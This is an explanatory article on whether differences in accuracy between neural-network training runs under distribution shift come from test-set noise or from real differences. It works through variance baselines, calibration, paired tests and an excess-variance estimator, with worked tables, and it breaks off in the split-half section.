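# Run-to-run differences in accuracy under distribution shift: test-set noise or real differences between models

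## Training runs, test examples and accuracy under distribution shift

A neural network learns a task by adjusting its weights, often millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs fit the training data. Several steps in this process are random, and programmers control most of the randomness with a random seed, a single number from which the computer generates its random choices. A training run is one execution of a training procedure with fixed data, architecture and settings. Two runs with different seeds produce networks with different weights.

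Such networks usually get similar scores on ordinary test data, but their scores can differ widely on data from another source. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary sentence pairs, but between 0% and 66% on pairs that swap subject and object.

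Accuracy under distribution shift can vary between runs because the runs learned different solutions. It can also vary because the test set is small, or because its examples are so similar that a chance difference between models affects many of them at once. Retraining and keeping the best model gains nothing if the variation is due to chance, but if the models really differ, a single run is a poor guide to what the same training procedure will produce next time.

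### What a random seed changes

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the sources of randomness in training. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in small batches, in shuffled order. Image classifiers are usually trained on randomly flipped or cropped copies of the pictures (data augmentation), and some networks have random units switched off at each step (dropout). Low-level graphics-processor software also returns very slightly different results from one execution to the next. Setting the random seed does not control this variation, but a programmer can turn it off, which slows the computation.

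Varying one source of randomness in training usually produces about as much spread in accuracy as varying all of them together. Summers and Dinneen trained small classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, 100 times for each source, holding the other sources fixed. The standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.21 and 0.26 percentage points for every source and every combination. Changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent gave 0.21. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated the exercise with 4,000 runs per setting. After 64 passes through the data, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 for varying everything. After only four passes, the figures were 0.38 and 0.45, which fits better with each source adding its own share of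 the spread.

Long training therefore amplifies almost any early difference. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect by removing all other randomness and slightly changing one of two identical networks. Changing a single weight early in training reliably led the two networks to different solutions, but the same change later did not. Networks that had already been pre-trained, meaning they had gone through a first long round of training on general data, were orders of magnitude more stable.

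That last point matters because most current work starts from a pre-trained model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further on a narrower task. Runs that differ only in the seed then differ in fewer ways. McCoy and colleagues kept BERT's starting weights fixed and varied only the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed sets the data order and the starting values of a small add-on to the model. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pre-trained 278 small language-model-style networks from scratch on synthetic statements about cities, then fine-tuned seven of them with fourteen different seeds each. For most of the seven, results varied much less with the fine-tuning seed than they had with the pre-training seed. The spread over fine-tuning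 seeds alone can therefore understate how much the whole procedure varies.

### In-distribution and shifted test sets

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the same distribution as the training data, usually a random portion of the data that researchers set aside before training. Shifted accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different distribution. Researchers can create such examples by altering existing ones, as in ImageNet-C, which adds blur, pixelation or simulated snow to photographs from the ImageNet benchmark. They can also collect new examples under other rules or with another instrument, such as a type of retinal camera absent from the training data. A third method is to write examples for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. The sentence pairs of McCoy and colleagues came from HANS, a test set of this third type. For example, "The doctor was paid by the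 actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it.

A network that relies on shared words and one that relies on who did what to whom give the same answer to most ordinary sentence pairs, so neither the training data nor a test set from the same source does much to distinguish them. The two networks can therefore score equally on that test set but differently under distribution shift.

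D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, show the mechanism in a case simple enough to solve on paper, a textbook model of an epidemic. Let N be the population, S the number of people still susceptible and I the number infected. If β is the rate of transmission and D the number of days a person stays infectious, infections change at the rate

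dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D.

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give growth of 0.3 per day and fit the early data equally well, but the first epidemic peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once and the second with about 40%. In the simulations of D'Amour and colleagues, fits that were identical on the early data predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, depending on the arbitrary starting value of D.

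This condition is called underspecification. Several solutions are equally accurate in distribution but behave differently under shift, and training does not determine which one it returns. A different failure occurs when the training data reward the wrong solution. D'Amour and colleagues' example of this second failure is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Because the marks carry real information about the diagnosis, any sufficiently accurate classifier would use them, and every run would fail in much the same way once they were gone. Low accuracy under shift is therefore not enough to show underspecification, which requires evidence that runs with matching in-distribution performance vary under shift.

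Runs with nearly equal accuracy on in-distribution data often differ much more under distribution shift. Across 50 ImageNet classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues found that accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Newer models show the same pattern. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, used six seeds to fine-tune a speech-recognition system built on a language model. The share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 points on held-out recordings like the training data and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The seed that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on Common Voice. Among Yang and Park's 278 networks, accuracy under shift after fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%, and runs that never generalized fitted the in-distribution task as well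 as those that did.

### The table of runs and examples

A single accuracy figure per run discards most of the information in the test results. The methods for separating chance from real differences instead use a table with one row per training run and one column per test example. Each cell is 1 if the run got the example wrong and 0 if it got it right. The average of a row is the run's error rate, which is one minus its accuracy. The average of a column is the per-example error rate, the share of runs that get the example wrong.

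Jordan's main table for CIFAR-10 has 60,000 rows and 10,000 columns. One column is for a picture that 36.2% of the runs classified correctly, so its per-example error rate is 63.8%. Most columns are less evenly split. McCoy and colleagues' table for ordinary sentence pairs has 100 rows and 9,815 columns, of which 6,526 contain only zeros and 526 contain only ones.

Column averages describe how hard the examples are. They do not determine how much the runs differ, as two small tables make plain. In the first, the errors are scattered:

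| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Run's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Run 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Run 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Run 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Per-example error rate | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | |

In the second, two runs are always right and two always wrong:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Run's error rate |
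|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Per-example error rate | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | |

Mean accuracy is 50% in both tables, overall and on each example, but the standard deviation of accuracy across runs is zero in the first and 50 percentage points in the second. The tables differ only in which errors occur in the same run. A run that misses example 1 also misses exactly one other example in the first table, and all three others in the second.

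The errors in the first table are spread more evenly across runs than they would be by chance. If each cell were independently random, some runs would make one error and others three, so their accuracies would differ even if no run had a lasting advantage. A spread in the row averages is therefore weak evidence of real differences between runs until we know how much spread random errors alone would produce.

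### What a real difference has to survive

Suppose one run scores two points higher than another on a shifted test set. Whether that gap counts as real depends on the conditions under which we require it to persist.

The weakest requirement for calling a difference in accuracy between two trained models real is that it reappear when they are tested again on the same examples. An image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so any difference between two classifiers meets this requirement. A difference between chatbots that sample their answers may not, because their scores can change when they answer the same questions again.

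A stronger requirement is that the gap hold on new examples from the same distribution. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example that meets the weaker requirement but not this one. Out of 100 true-or-false questions, model A answers 50 correctly and model B 52, and neither ever changes an answer, so B will always lead on these questions. But if each model has a 50% chance of answering a newly drawn question correctly, the number correct in a set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A lead of two is therefore no reason to expect B to lead on another 100 questions. That wouldn't matter for a driving test with published questions, but most benchmarks are samples meant to represent a larger set of questions.

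Jordan compared fully trained runs that differed only in their seed. He split the CIFAR-10 test set into halves of 5,000 pictures and selected the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. This is an in-distribution result, and shifted data can behave differently. Ginjala and colleagues measured the ratio of worst to best error rates across accent groups in their speech system, then enlarged the accent test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. The margin of error due to the finite test set shrank ninefold, but the standard deviation of the ratio across seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219. If the small test set had caused the spread across seeds, that spread should have shrunk along with the margin of error.

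How well a seed's advantage carries over from one set of test data to another also depends on what is measured. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small changes cannot alter the network's answer. The correlation between a seed's results on two sets of test data was 96.3% for one dataset and 45.5% for another, compared with 3.1% for ordinary accuracy in Jordan's work.

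The strictest test of a gap between runs is whether it holds in new shifted domains, where a domain is one source of shifted data, such as a hospital or a camera type. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, includes Camelyon17, a task of detecting tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Across ten seeds, accuracy was consistent on in-distribution images and somewhat less consistent at one unseen hospital. At a second unseen hospital the standard deviation was 6.4 points, and scores at the first did not reliably predict which runs would do well at the second. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports a still wider range on the same task, from about 50% to 95% at an unseen hospital among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, but those models differed in architecture as well as seed. Jordan's ImageNet classifiers also showed real differences in accuracy on sketches,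 and these were unrelated to their scores on photographs of objects in unusual settings.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, draw the same distinctions for comparisons between training methods and explain which data inform each. More training runs give a more precise estimate of a difference on the existing test examples. Resampling those examples, or drawing new ones, gives the uncertainty about the population they came from. Neither addresses the choice of benchmark, for which one needs several benchmarks or an explicit model of how benchmarks arise.

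### Whether runs vary, and whether one run is better

It is easy to confuse the question of whether runs in the table vary with the question of whether run A is better than run B. The first is about the training procedure, and so about all the networks it could produce, while the second is about two networks that already exist. Answering one may not answer the other.

Suppose the true accuracies of runs on a shifted distribution have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the finite test set adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to each score. The variances add, so the observed variance will be about 5, compared with 4 from noise alone. With 200 runs, the estimate of the variance is uncertain by roughly 10%, which is precise enough to show that the runs really differ. It is harder to tell which of two particular runs is better, because noise alone produces gaps between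 them with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, twice that of the real gaps. An observed lead of 3 points is therefore only weak evidence that the leading run is better.

A paired comparison is the natural way to compare two particular runs. It compares their results example by example, and only the examples that one run gets right and the other gets wrong affect the outcome. The procedure assumes that somebody chose the two runs before looking at the scores. Ginjala and colleagues compared the most widely separated pair among their six seeds. Because they had picked the pair after seeing the spread, they used the comparison only to describe the size of the gap. Their evidence that seeds matter came from a separate test that used every run in a balanced grid.

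Comparing two training methods is harder because each method can produce many networks. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues, for medical imaging, that if two seeds of the same model can differ by a statistically significant margin, then a significant margin between one network from each of two methods may reflect only the seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* therefore treats retraining an unchanged recipe as the control condition, and any claimed effect of a new recipe has to exceed the spread among the retrained copies. For pre-trained language models, *The MultiBERTs* (2021) separates the pre-training seed, the fine-tuning seed and the finite test set as sources of uncertainty in the same comparison.

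## How much spread a finite test set produces by chance

### One network on freshly drawn examples

A network's score on a test set differs by luck from its accuracy on the whole distribution behind that set. To see how large this luck is, let p be the accuracy on the distribution and draw one example at random. The network gets it right with probability p. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean result is p, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is

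p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

For n independently drawn examples the variances add up to np(1 − p). Averaging the results instead of summing them divides the variance by n², so the variance of the score is

p(1 − p)/n.

For a network with 94.42% accuracy and a test set of 10,000 examples, the binomial baseline is a standard deviation of √(0.9442 × 0.0558/10,000), or 0.23 percentage points. Small test sets are much noisier. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the standard deviation at 4 points for a language model that solves half the problems.

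The formula describes the spread in accuracy when one network is tested on a new test set each time. When training runs are compared on a benchmark, the networks change and the test set stays the same. If the set happens to contain unusually many hard pictures, every run scores lower and the differences between their scores barely change. In the extreme case, every run gets the same 94% of the pictures right and the rest wrong. All runs then have exactly the same score, but the binomial baseline still gives a standard deviation of 0.24 points.

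### Many runs on the same examples

A better yardstick keeps the examples fixed and lets only the training vary. Let e_i be the per-example error rate of example i. A new run gets this example wrong with probability e_i, so by the same calculation as before its result has variance e_i(1 − e_i). This is largest, at 1/4, for an example that half the runs miss, and zero for an example that all runs get right or all get wrong. If runs err on different examples independently, the variances again add, and the variance of a run's error rate (and so of its accuracy) is

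(1/n²) Σ e_i(1 − e_i).

This is the independent-errors baseline. The e_i come from the column averages of the table of runs and examples. With only R runs, the estimate is on average (R − 1)/R times the true value, so multiplying it by R/(R − 1) corrects the bias.

The two baselines differ by an exact amount. Write ē for the mean of the e_i, which is also the mean error rate of the runs. The mean of the squares e_i² equals ē² plus the variance of the e_i across examples, so

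(1/n) Σ e_i(1 − e_i) = ē − ē² − Var(e_i) = ē(1 − ē) − Var(e_i).

Dividing by n gives

binomial baseline = independent-errors baseline + Var(e_i)/n.

The binomial and independent-errors baselines agree only if every example is equally hard, and difficulty varies widely in real test sets. In McCoy and colleagues' table of 100 BERT runs, 7,052 of the 9,815 examples have the same result in every run, so they add nothing to the independent-errors baseline. The other 2,763 each add at most 1/4 to the variance of the number of correct answers, which limits that baseline's standard deviation to 0.27 percentage points. The binomial baseline for the same runs, at about 84% accuracy, is 0.37 points.

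The binomial baseline is too large, so it can hide real differences between runs. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, and their accuracy on its 50,000 validation images averaged 71.0%. The binomial baseline is 0.20 points, while the observed standard deviation was 0.118. If the runs had also differed in true accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.16 points, a large effect for this benchmark, the observed standard deviation would have risen only to about 0.20. Anyone using the binomial baseline would then have attributed all of the spread to chance.

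The independent-errors baseline has its own weak point, the assumption that a network's errors on different examples are independent. Wang uses the same identity for chatbots that sample their answers, where the assumption is safe because the model makes a separate random draw for each question. But a training seed determines a network's answers to all questions at once, so we need to check on data whether its errors are independent.

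### The check on CIFAR-10

Jordan's 60,000 runs on CIFAR-10, each with 64 passes through the training data, had a mean accuracy of 94.42%. The independent-errors baseline, computed from the per-example error rates, predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Simulating the 10,000 test images as independent coin flips, each biased by that image's error rate, also closely reproduced the shape of the distribution of scores. The binomial baseline overstates the variance by a factor of about 2.5. By the identity above, the per-example error rates therefore have a standard deviation of about 18 points around their mean of 5.6%.

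Jordan also checked whether runs classify pairs of pictures independently. In one pair, 36.2% of runs classified the first picture correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs in the test set, only five deviated from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

The check on pairs sounds more impressive than the match between 0.145 and 0.149, but it is much the weaker evidence. Without the assumption of independence, the variance of a run's accuracy is

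(1/n²) [Σ e_i(1 − e_i) + Σ cov(i, j)],

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different examples and cov(i, j) is the covariance of their errors across runs. The first sum has 10,000 terms and the second almost 100 million, so covariances far too small to notice in any one pair can dominate the total.

When Jordan stopped training after four passes, accuracy varied more between runs than the baseline predicts. The standard deviation was 0.56 points instead of 0.22, which is 6.5 times the variance. This implies an average covariance of about 0.00003 between the results on two pictures, while the average variance of a single picture's result was about 0.05. A typical correlation of roughly 0.0005 between errors was therefore enough to multiply the variance by 6.5. The baseline also underestimated the spread after 16 passes, though by less, and before any training, when accuracy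 ranged from about 6% to 14%.

The independent-errors baseline thus accurately describes fully trained runs on in-distribution test data, and in other settings it serves as a null hypothesis. Variance above the baseline is excess variance, which can be used to estimate the distribution-wise variance. Jordan found significant excess variance on three shifted versions of ImageNet, even among fully trained runs.

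### A shortcut from the error rate alone

Computing the independent-errors baseline requires the results of several runs on every example. For tasks with two classes, Jordan derives a shortcut that needs only the mean error rate. The shortcut relies on class-wise calibration, which *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) defines. Training runs are class-wise calibrated if, for every class k and every share q, a share q of the examples that a share q of runs assign to class k belong to that class. For example, if the runs are calibrated, 35% of the pictures that exactly 35% of runs call cats are cats.

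Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and consider the examples that a share q of runs assign to A. By calibration, a share q of them belong to A, and on these the per-example error rate is 1 − q. The remaining share 1 − q belong to B, with an error rate of q. The mean error rate in the group is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

The variance e_i(1 − e_i) is q(1 − q) for every example in the group, whichever class it belongs to. This is exactly half the group's mean error rate. Since it holds for every q, it holds for the whole distribution, and the independent-errors baseline becomes, on average over test sets,

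err/(2n),

where err is the mean error rate. When errors are rare, this is about half the binomial baseline.

Jordan tested the formula on the 511 two-class tasks made by sorting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. Across these tasks, the formula predicted the spread between runs with an R² of 0.996, and its mean squared error was 70 times smaller than that of the binomial baseline. With more than two classes, calibration gives only a lower bound on the variance, err/(nk) for k classes. For ordinary ten-class CIFAR-10, the bound gives a standard deviation of 0.07 points, half the observed value, so it has little practical use.

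### Whether calibration survives distribution shift

The baseline can also be derived without assuming calibration. The probability that exactly one of two independently trained runs gets example i right is 2e_i(1 − e_i). If d is the expected share of examples that only one of the two runs gets right, the independent-errors baseline is therefore exactly d/(2n). In a two-class task, two runs give different answers precisely when one of them is right, so d is their disagreement rate. The shortcut err/(2n) is then correct to the extent that the error rate equals the disagreement rate.

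Jiang and colleagues measured both rates. For 100 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with different initial weights, the mean error rate was 33.7% and the mean disagreement 30.7%. The match is close but not perfect, even in distribution. They also trained networks on one part of PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and tested them on the others. These are some of their results for networks pre-trained on ImageNet:

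| Trained on | Tested on | Error rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Cartoons | Paintings | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Photographs | Paintings | 33.2% | 26.5% |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

Calibration holds under some shifts and fails badly under others, and the error rate is only a rough guide to which. Where it fails, the error rate is nearly always higher than the rate at which runs disagree, as it was in 11 of the 12 shifted combinations, because the runs agree with each other on wrong answers. In a two-class task with the error and disagreement rates for photographs and cartoons, err/(2n) would overstate the chance variance 3.2 times, and so hide real differences, as the binomial baseline does.

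Kirsch and Gal (2022) examined calibration in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Class-wise calibration was markedly worse on CINIC-10. On both datasets, it also worsened as they included examples on which the runs disagreed more. These examples contribute most to the spread between runs. However, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off while calibration kept worsening. Poor calibration therefore makes the shortcut untrustworthy but doesn't determine how far off it will be.

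Kirsch and Gal's main objection is that checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the error rate directly. Similarly, with labels and two runs, one can count the examples that only one run gets right and use d/(2n) to estimate the baseline for any number of classes. The shortcut is useful for guessing the chance spread on in-distribution data from a published accuracy figure, but there is little reason to use it on shifted data.

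### Resampling the test examples

The bootstrap is a general method for estimating how much a score would change with a new test set. It treats the existing examples as a stand-in for the distribution and draws new test sets from them:

1. Take one run's results, a right or wrong for each of the n examples.
2. Draw n of these results at random with replacement, so that some examples appear several times and others (about 37%) not at all.
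3. Compute the accuracy on this resampled test set.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the standard deviation of the accuracies.

For the accuracy of a single run, the bootstrap gives the same answer as √(p(1 − p)/n), and the formula is quicker. The bootstrap is useful for scores that have no simple formula, such as the ratio between error rates in two groups. Step 2 also assumes that the examples are independent draws, so the bootstrap usually underestimates the spread if the test set consists of clusters, such as several images from each patient.

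Every resampled test set reuses the answers from a single training run, so the bootstrap doesn't measure how accuracy would vary with another seed. A narrow bootstrap interval around 80% is thus compatible with the next run scoring 60%. The opposite mistake is also common. Wang criticizes evaluations whose error bars come only from repeating an experiment on the same questions, because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Covering both sources requires resampling runs and examples together.

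Comparing two runs requires a paired version. If one resamples the examples separately for run A and run B, A may get an easy test set and B a hard one, which never happens when both take the same test. The paired bootstrap draws each example once and keeps both runs' results on it together. A resampled set with many hard examples then lowers both scores, and most of the effect cancels in the difference. In symbols,

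Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

and the covariance is large when both runs find the same examples hard.

Wang illustrates the gain with two versions of a coding model, trained from the same starting point and tested on 500 real software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One version was ahead throughout training. Its lead was indistinguishable from chance with separate resampling, but was 1.7 standard deviations with paired resampling. Averaging each version's results over five consecutive saved copies of the model, which reduces the randomness in individual answers, raised the lead to 3.5 standard deviations.

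### A worked comparison of two runs

When each result is simply right or wrong, one can do the paired comparison by hand. Suppose two runs, chosen in advance, take a shifted test set of 1,000 examples:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 700 | 75 |
| A wrong | 45 | 180 |

Run A scores 77.5% and run B 74.5%. The gap comes entirely from the 120 examples that only one run gets right. If the two networks were equally accurate on the distribution, A and B would be equally likely to get each of these examples right, so the number A gets right would behave like the number of heads in 120 tosses of a fair coin.

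This is the sign test, known as McNemar's test when the results are right or wrong. The difference between the two counts, 75 − 45 = 30, has a standard deviation of √(75 + 45) = 10.95 under the coin-toss hypothesis. The observed difference is 2.7 standard deviations from zero, and chance would produce one at least this large, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. When the counts are small, the normal approximation is poor and it is better to compute the coin-toss probability exactly. For example, a fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 8 against 2 about 11% of the time.

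An unpaired comparison of the same two scores would have missed the difference. Under the binomial baseline, the standard deviation is about 1.35 points for each run and 1.9 points for the gap between them, so a 3-point lead is only 1.6 standard deviations. The paired bootstrap, by contrast, gives almost the same answer as the sign test. Wang shows that their variances differ only by a term that is negligible when the runs are close.

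The sign test checks for two particular runs what the independent-errors baseline checks for the whole set, namely whether their accuracies differ by more than independent errors would produce. In terms of accuracy, the test's standard deviation for the gap is √120/1,000, or 1.1 points. If d is again the share of examples that only one run gets right, the corresponding variance is d/n. This is twice d/(2n), as expected for the difference between two runs with independent errors. For instance, two CIFAR-10 runs should differ in correctness on about 420 of the 10,000 pictures, and the gap between their scores should have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

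If runs differed only by chance, about 5% of seed pairs should differ significantly at the usual 5% threshold. Wang plotted such pairs for language models trained with different seeds. More pairs than expected differed significantly on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and fewer did on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. So whether a seed makes a real difference can depend on the benchmark, even without a deliberate distribution shift.

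In the worked example, the significant result is good evidence that A is more accurate than B on the shifted distribution, if the examples are independent.

### The best and worst of many runs

All of this assumes that nobody looked at the scores before choosing the pair. The best of 50 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean and the worst is equally far below, so the best and worst of 50 runs differ by about 4.5 standard deviations by chance alone. The expected difference is 2.3 standard deviations for 5 runs, 3.1 for 10 and 5.0 for 100.

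The gap between two runs chosen in advance has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run. In a sign test, a distance of 4.5 single-run standard deviations between the best and worst of 50 runs therefore counts as 4.5/√2 = 3.2 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of about 0.0015 even if all the runs are equally good. Eight runs are enough for the expected distance between best and worst to pass the conventional 5% threshold.

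Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, drew attention to such gaps by training image classifiers with up to 10,000 seeds. The best and worst were 1.82 points apart on CIFAR-10, and with only 50 seeds they were nearly half a point apart on ImageNet. Picard points out that computer-vision researchers widely regard differences of this size as significant, enough to support publication at selective conferences. In units of standard deviations, however, the gaps are what a bell curve would lead one to expect:

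| Classifier | Runs | Standard deviation | Best minus worst | Ratio | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 0.23 | 1.82 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, long training | 500 | 0.20 | 1.27 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50, self-supervised | 50 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer, self-supervised | 50 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

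The best and worst seeds here are therefore just the extremes of many draws from an ordinary distribution. Picard's warning about published results still holds, since a researcher who tries many variants and reports the best is selecting from the upper tail. But Picard also infers that some seeds are intrinsically better than others because the spread stayed the same once training had converged. This doesn't follow, since independent errors on a fixed test set would also produce a stable spread. Jordan found that seeds with high scores on the CIFAR-10 test set do no better than others on new images, which suggests that such errors explain most of the spread.

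The range of accuracies across 50 runs is about 4.5 times their standard deviation for any bell-shaped spread, so this ratio can't show whether the spread comes from chance or from real differences between models. On the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, Jordan estimates that true accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.257 points, so any 50 runs should include a pair whose true accuracies differ by more than a point. To judge whether a range is due to chance, one has to compare it with 4.5 times the independent-errors baseline, not with 4.5 times the observed standard deviation.

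Even a rough version of this comparison is sometimes decisive. Since e_i(1 − e_i) is at most 1/4, the standard deviation from independent errors is at most 1/(2√n), whatever the error rates. The 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues ranged in accuracy from 0% to 66% on sentences that swap subject and object. Independent errors would be expected to produce a range that wide only if the test set had about 14 sentences or fewer. The test set is larger than that, so either the runs really differ or their errors on these sentences are far from independent. Both may be true, since the sentences all follow the same pattern.

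## Estimating how much runs differ beyond chance

When accuracy varies between runs by more than the independent-errors baseline predicts, errors on different examples must tend to occur in the same runs. Jordan uses the excess variance on one finite test set to estimate how much the runs' accuracies vary on the whole distribution from which the test set was drawn, even though nobody can measure a single run's accuracy on that distribution exactly.

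### Why shared errors measure real differences

If some runs are better than others at recognizing drawings, a run that misclassifies one drawing is more likely to be one of the worse runs, and so more likely to misclassify another. Errors on different drawings therefore tend to be positively correlated across runs. If all runs are equally accurate on drawings, some pairs of drawings may still have correlated errors, but the positive and negative correlations cancel out across pairs.

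This relation is exact. For one run, let d(x) be its result on example x (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) minus the per-example error rate of x. The average of d(x) over the whole distribution is the amount by which the run's true error rate differs from the mean of all runs. The distribution-wise variance is the average of this amount squared, across runs. Squaring an average over x is the same as averaging the product d(x)d(x′) over two independent draws x and x′. And for any given pair, the average of d(x)d(x′) across runs is by definition the covariance of the errors on x and x′. Hence

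distribution-wise variance = average of cov(x, x′) over independent draws x and x′.

To connect this with a finite test set, write σ² for the distribution-wise variance and V for the average of e(1 − e) over the distribution, where e is the per-example error rate. The variance of a run's score on n examples is a sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². Averaged over all the test sets one might have drawn, this comes to

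V/n + (1 − 1/n)σ² = σ² + (V − σ²)/n.

The covariance of two results never exceeds the average of their variances, so σ² is at most V. Test-set variance therefore overestimates distribution-wise variance on average. Solving for σ², and using the independent-errors baseline in place of V/n, gives Jordan's estimator:

estimate of σ² = n/(n − 1) × (test-set variance − independent-errors baseline).

The bracketed term is the excess variance. The estimate is unbiased (right on average over test sets) and equals the average covariance over all distinct pairs of test examples. The pairwise formula in Jordan's appendix counts every pair twice, giving double the correct value. For CIFAR-10, the subtraction requires computing 10,000 variances instead of 50 million covariances.

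### From a table to an estimate

Here are four runs on five examples, with 1 for an error:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Example 5 | Run's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/5 |
| Run 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 |
| Run 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4/5 |

The mean error rate is 0.4, and the squared deviations from it add up to 0.40. Dividing by the number of runs minus one gives a test-set variance of 0.133. By the same rule, each of the first four columns has a variance of 1/3, and the fifth has a variance of zero. The independent-errors baseline is (4/3)/25 = 0.053. The test-set variance exceeds this baseline by 0.080, and multiplying the excess by 5/4 gives an estimated variance of 0.10, or a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, compared with 37 points for the raw scores.

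Averaging the covariances gives the same answer. Runs 3 and 4 both miss examples 1, 2 and 3, so each of the three pairs among these examples has a covariance of 1/3. The other seven pairs have a covariance of zero, so the average over all ten pairs is 0.10.

The estimate can also be negative, even though a true variance cannot, because the estimator subtracts one noisy number from another. In an earlier table of four runs and four examples, every run missed exactly two examples, so the test-set variance is zero. The baseline is 1/12, and the estimate is −1/9. If the true variance is zero, an unbiased estimator must sometimes give values below zero to balance those above it. A negative estimate is no sign of real differences. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) reports negative estimates as zero, which is sensible for a single result but makes the average of many such results too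 high.

The estimator assumes that the test examples are independent draws from the distribution of interest and that the runs are independent of each other. It doesn't require calibration, a particular number of classes or a bell-shaped spread. It also doesn't require the test data to resemble the training data, so it applies unchanged to shifted test sets. Jordan notes that the proof works for any per-example score, including the size of a numerical error.

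Both premises can fail. If the test set consists of clusters of related examples, the clusters raise the average covariance even when the runs would do equally well on a broader sample. If all runs fine-tune the same pre-trained model, only the fine-tuning is independent across runs, so the estimate covers only variation from that stage.

### The split-half test

Jordan's split-half comparison on CIFAR-10 is a simpler check because it needs only two scores per run. A real advantage should raise a run's score on both halves of the test set, while luck on one half doesn't affect the score on the other.

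This test measures the same quantity as the estimator. The covariance between the two scores is the average covariance over pairs with one example in each half, and no example's own variance enters into it. Averaged over every possible way of halving the test set, it equals Jordan's estimate exactly. If B is the independent-errors baseline for the full set, each half has a chance variance of about 2B, so the correlation between halves should be roughly

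σ²/(σ² + 2B).

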